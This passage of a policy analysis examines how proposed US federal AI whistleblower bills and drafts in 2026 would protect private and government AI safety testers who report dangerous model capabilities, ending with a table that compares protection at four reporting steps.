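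The bill uses the contributing-factor standard, so an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the employer's action against her. To defend itself, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins gets her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, but if she has no final decision after 180 days, she can take the case to a jury in federal court.

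The bill lets a tester sue up to six years after the retaliation, or in some cases up to ten, and Gitau and colleagues count these limits among its strengths. But she must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and the bill sets no deadline for that complaint except through the airline safety law, whose procedures it uses and which allows 90 days. A tester who spends four months looking for another job before she sees a lawyer could therefore lose a claim she thought she had years to bring. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedures but expressly allows 180 days, and Congress could write the same deadline into this bill.

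No contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive these rights, and an arbitration agreement cannot keep an employee out of court. But the bill doesn't forbid companies from writing confidentiality agreements that appear to prohibit reporting, and employees who don't know their rights may obey them. This omission is surprising because Sen. Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about restrictive agreements in 2024, as Grassley's office noted when it announced the bill.

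### Could a court add the manager rule?

The bill does not mention job duties, so a developer could ask a judge to apply the manager rule, which protects an employee only if she steps outside her job. But the bill's wording favours the evaluator. McKenzie, the personnel director, lost under a law that protects people who have "filed any complaint", and the court required her to have taken a position against the company. The AI bill protects "any lawful act" done in "providing information" to a supervisor. An evaluator who files a test result with her manager is doing that, even if she takes no position against the company.

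Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees who provide information to a supervisor, and in *Robinson* the Labor Department's review board held that it covers an auditor's routine reports. A judge could infer that Congress wanted the same result when it used similar words again. But judges no longer have to defer to the board, and at least one federal court has required a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower to act outside her role to qualify for protection.

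If a new AI law had no ordinary-course clause, the developer's best argument would be that Congress knew how to protect job-duty reports and chose not to. That argument is weak against Sarbanes-Oxley, which is older than the laws with ordinary-course clauses, but a new AI law would come after them.

Most judges would probably still side with the evaluator. Safety staff are the most likely to tell a supervisor about an AI danger, and a law that covers such reports would make little sense if it excluded theirs. But an evaluator might wait years for an appeals court to decide the question, and until then the developer could use the uncertainty to press her to accept a smaller settlement.

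### A first report comes before any response

Even if every judge rejected the manager rule, the bill might not cover a tester's first report. It protects reports that someone has failed to respond appropriately to a danger, not reports of the danger alone. When a tester first reports her finding, nobody has had a chance to respond.

Suppose a tester reports on Monday that a model can help a novice poison a reservoir. The company dismisses her on Tuesday, before anyone has decided what to do about the model, and releases it unchanged on Friday. Read literally, the bill would not have protected her report, because it described a danger but no failure to respond to it. If the company had waited until after the release and she had complained again, the second complaint would have been protected, so a company that wants to punish a tester is safer if it acts quickly.

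She might still be protected, but she couldn't count on it. The bill covers information "regarding" a violation, and a generous judge could decide that this includes her finding, because it concerns the danger that the company went on to ignore. Or, if an earlier test happened to have shown the same danger and the company did nothing, the failure had already happened when she reported it. By contrast, a tester who finds that outsiders could steal the model is protected immediately, because that part of the bill doesn't depend on how the company responds.

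Gitau and colleagues, who work for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), want Congress to delete the phrase, which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that it makes an employee prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and lets the employer defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This overstates the employee's burden a little, since she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But they are right that the meaning of "appropriately" is unclear and that courts would take years to settle it.

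Senators may have had a sensible reason for the phrase, which is to keep routine reports from becoming grounds for lawsuits. Evaluators report dangers all the time, and a company that fixes them has done nothing wrong. But such a company also has no good reason to punish the person who found the danger, so a law against punishing that person puts little burden on it.

### Why the bill misses some outside testers

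The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker "any compensation" for work. Under this definition, the employer of an evaluator at a non-profit that tests a developer's model without charge is the non-profit. She could sue the non-profit if it dismissed her for telling a federal agency about the developer's violation, but she could not sue the developer for demanding her dismissal, because the developer pays her nothing.

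Even if the developer paid for the test, the evaluator's position would change little, because the money would go to her organisation. The bill protects internal reports only when they go to someone at her own employer, so if she told only the developer's safety team, she might have no claim against anyone. A volunteer red teamer has no employer under the bill.

Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would extend the word "employer" to any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays the person. They would also change "individual" to "person", which in federal law includes organisations, so a testing organisation could sue a developer that cut off its access for reporting a danger.

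The remedies would then need to change too. Double back pay gives nothing to someone who was never paid, and an organisation has no job to be reinstated to. The bill allows "any other appropriate remedy", which might include an order to restore access, but Congress should state this explicitly. People who attack a public chatbot uninvited would remain unprotected, because they have neither special access nor an agreement.

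### The other July 2026 amendments

Gitau and colleagues propose more than a dozen changes. None is an ordinary-course clause, but several would still matter a good deal to evaluators.

One proposed fix would count equity as part of lost pay. Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court left out the equity and doubled only the salary, an engineer who lost a year's work would receive about $557,000 before interest, which is only what she would have earned anyway.

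Another amendment would cover reports of violations of state AI law. Without it, the federal law would not protect an employee who reports that her company has broken SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. The amendments would also protect someone who refuses an order she reasonably believes would break the law. For example, they would protect a tester who refuses to delete a failed result when told to, as well as one who objects.

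The proposed ban on impeding reports follows the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and would make it unlawful even to maintain an agreement that employees could reasonably read as forbidding a report. Another amendment, which resembles the EU Whistleblower Directive, would allow publication if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. This would give the tester some protection at step 4 of the four-step example, when she publishes her finding. A court could also order a developer to keep her in her job during the case.

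The penalties are the most aggressive part. A company could pay up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. SB 53's highest penalty for retaliation is $10,000. Managers who knowingly and wilfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Since evaluators report dangers, the longer sentence would apply in most of their cases. A large fine is easy to justify, but the risk of five years in prison may stop managers from giving evaluators honest criticism, even though the offence requires an intent to retaliate.

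### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Coons proposed adding AI whistleblower protections to the annual defence authorisation bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, among more than 500 that senators submitted on 24 June. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which allowed senators to call it up later but did not make it part of the bill.

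Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and say the amendment extends them to contractors. That bill already covers independent contractors, so this may not be a real difference. If the amendment keeps the bill's wording on responses to danger, a tester's first report has the same weakness under both.

### The Great American AI Act draft

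Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a much broader discussion draft in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) takes most of its whistleblower section from the Senate bill, including the remedies, the ban on waivers and the definition of an employer. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law related to AI, leaving out security lapses and failures to respond to danger.

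The draft would at least create some federal requirements that developers could violate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A failed test would not in itself break federal law, but releasing a model without the safeguards that the framework requires above a certain threshold would, and a tester anywhere in the country could report that.

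The draft may also protect warnings of danger, though its sponsors' summary mentions only violations of federal AI law. Besides AI violations, it covers "any other lawful disclosure" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b) of Title 5, the main provisions of the Whistleblower Protection Act. Paragraph (8) includes disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A developer would argue that paragraph (8) applies to disclosures by federal employees and so doesn't cover private testers. But that reading would give the clause very little effect in a section about AI companies.

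If the tester won that argument, she might face a new problem. The special rule for federal investigators determines which job-duty reports count under paragraph (8). A developer could argue that the draft adopts this rule along with the paragraph, so a private evaluator whose main job is finding wrongdoing must prove a retaliatory motive. The tester could reply that the draft sets its own burdens of proof. S. 4100 would end the dispute by deleting the rule, but it would be simpler for the House to write "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" directly into the draft.

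The draft also requires large developers to hire licensed outside auditors. An auditor that concludes its earlier findings no longer hold must tell the government within seven days. If a developer's breach of the audit requirements poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor has seven days to refer it to the Attorney General. A legal duty to report makes it harder for a client to call the report disloyal, as with the accounting firms that audit public companies. The draft also shields auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they have audited. But it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor, and an auditor's employees could bring retaliation claims only against the auditor. The audit section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

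Despite these gains, some employees would be worse off, because for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws of general applicability. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law would therefore remain enforceable.

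Under the draft federal act, a California tester who reports that her company violated its framework would lose little protection, because section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting a violation of the new federal law. A tester who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger could lose more. SB 53 protects her now, but a developer could argue that the federal act displaced all of SB 53, including its whistleblower chapter. She could answer that the chapter regulates employment, not model development. If she lost that argument, she would have to rely on the draft's unclear reference to Title 5.

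### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals protects anyone yet. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, shows the AI Whistleblower Protection Act still in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. S. 4100 went to the Senate's homeland security committee, and the Great American AI Act draft has no bill number. SA 6115 can become law only if its text is in the defence bill that both houses pass, usually in December.

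The contractors bill has gone furthest. It has passed the Senate and, according to Newsroom America, was among three Senate bills on the House floor listing for 30 November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the proposals, including this one, that are not enacted by 3 January 2027.

### A model ordinary-course clause

Congress could settle the job-duty question by adding three sentences to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, at the end of section 3(a):

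> This subsection applies whether the covered individual provides the information at the individual's initiative or in the ordinary course of the individual's duties. It applies even if the recipient already knew the information. The burdens of proof are the same in every case.

The first sentence adapts the consumer-product safety law of 2008, replacing "employee" with "individual" because the bill also covers contractors. The second follows Title 5, which protects a federal employee even if someone has already disclosed the same information. An evaluator needs this because her manager has often seen the result before she explains why it worries her. The third avoids repeating what Congress did in 2012, when it protected federal employees' job-duty reports but made retaliation for them harder to prove. It also follows the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' recommendation to protect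 such reports without heightened scrutiny.

The clause would do little for a first report unless Congress also changed the definition of an AI violation. Deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond to a" would leave "any substantial and specific danger", which is close to the standard for federal employees. The bill protects a mistaken report if the employee reasonably believed that some "conduct" was an AI violation, but a dangerous capability is a property of a model, and a developer could argue that it is not conduct. Replacing "conduct" with "matter" would protect a tester who made an honest mistake about what the model can do.

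With these changes, the Act would protect the tester when she tells her manager that the model could help someone poison a reservoir, though it might still not protect her if she only recorded a score in a spreadsheet.

### What employers could object to

Developers currently choose whether to give most outside evaluators access. If ending that access could lead to a lawsuit, some developers may grant less of it, and the public would learn less about their models. This is a serious drawback, but Congress could reduce it by protecting access only for the period in the written agreement, so that a developer could decline to renew without giving a reason. Testing organisations would still fear losing the next agreement, which is a large part of the pressure on them. The drawback is smaller where the law requires audits, because a developer cannot then avoid the risk of a lawsuit by refusing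 access to all evaluators.

The 90-day presumption of retaliation that AIWI and CARMA propose is harder to defend for evaluators than for other employees. California already has such a presumption, but most findings reveal no breach of the law and so don't start the 90 days there. Under a federal law that covers dangers, a red teamer who tests for weapons risks might report a substantial danger every month, so any dismissal would fall within 90 days of a report. It would be fairer to start the period only with her first report of each danger. She could still win without the presumption, since the contributing-factor standard already lets her use the timing as evidence.

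Federal courts have applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, which weakens another objection a company could raise, that "danger" is too vague and that an employee who loses an argument about product policy could present her side as a safety warning. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a police chief who had warned that her force was too small, the Federal Circuit considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was. A tester who has watched a model complete most of an attack could meet that test, but an employee who thinks that AI may go badly for humanity some day probably could not.

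Developers also have a reasonable concern about secrets. A report that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and the bill would let an employee send it to any member of Congress without telling her company first. New York's law usually requires employees to give the employer a chance to correct the problem. Congress could add a similar rule, with an exception for emergencies. This would put little burden on evaluators, who have normally told the company already. Congress could also limit protection to the details an official needs to understand the danger, which would rarely include the full recipe.

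### The four steps under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to the tester in the four-step example, who finds that a model fails its developer's published threshold. It assumes that the model poses a substantial and specific danger, that its release would break no existing federal law, and that the developer has neither lied about the result nor taken federal contracts. It does not cover state law. "Amended Act" means the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with AIWI and CARMA's amendments, the model clause and the change from "conduct" to "matter". The first two rows show a government tester with the same finding.

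| Law | 1. Tells her manager | 2. Tells senior leadership | 3. Tells a public authority | 4. Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester, current law | Yes, but she may have to prove a retaliatory motive | Same as step 1 | Yes, usually under the ordinary burden of proof | Yes, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release |
| Government tester, S. 4100 | Yes, under the ordinary burden | Yes, under the ordinary burden | Yes, under the ordinary burden | Same as current law |
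| Private tester, current federal law | No | No | No | No |
| Private tester, S. 4100 | No | No | No | No |
| Private tester, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Doubtful, because the company has not yet responded | Probably, if she says that overruling her was an inadequate response | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Private tester, SA 6115 | Same as the Act, if it keeps the Act's wording | Same | Same | No |
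| Private tester, amended Act | Yes, if she explains the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, if official channels have failed or would be futile, or the danger is imminent and serious |
| Private tester, Great American AI Act draft | Doubtful, because a failed test is not a breach | Probably, if the release would break the developer's framework | Yes, on the same condition | No |
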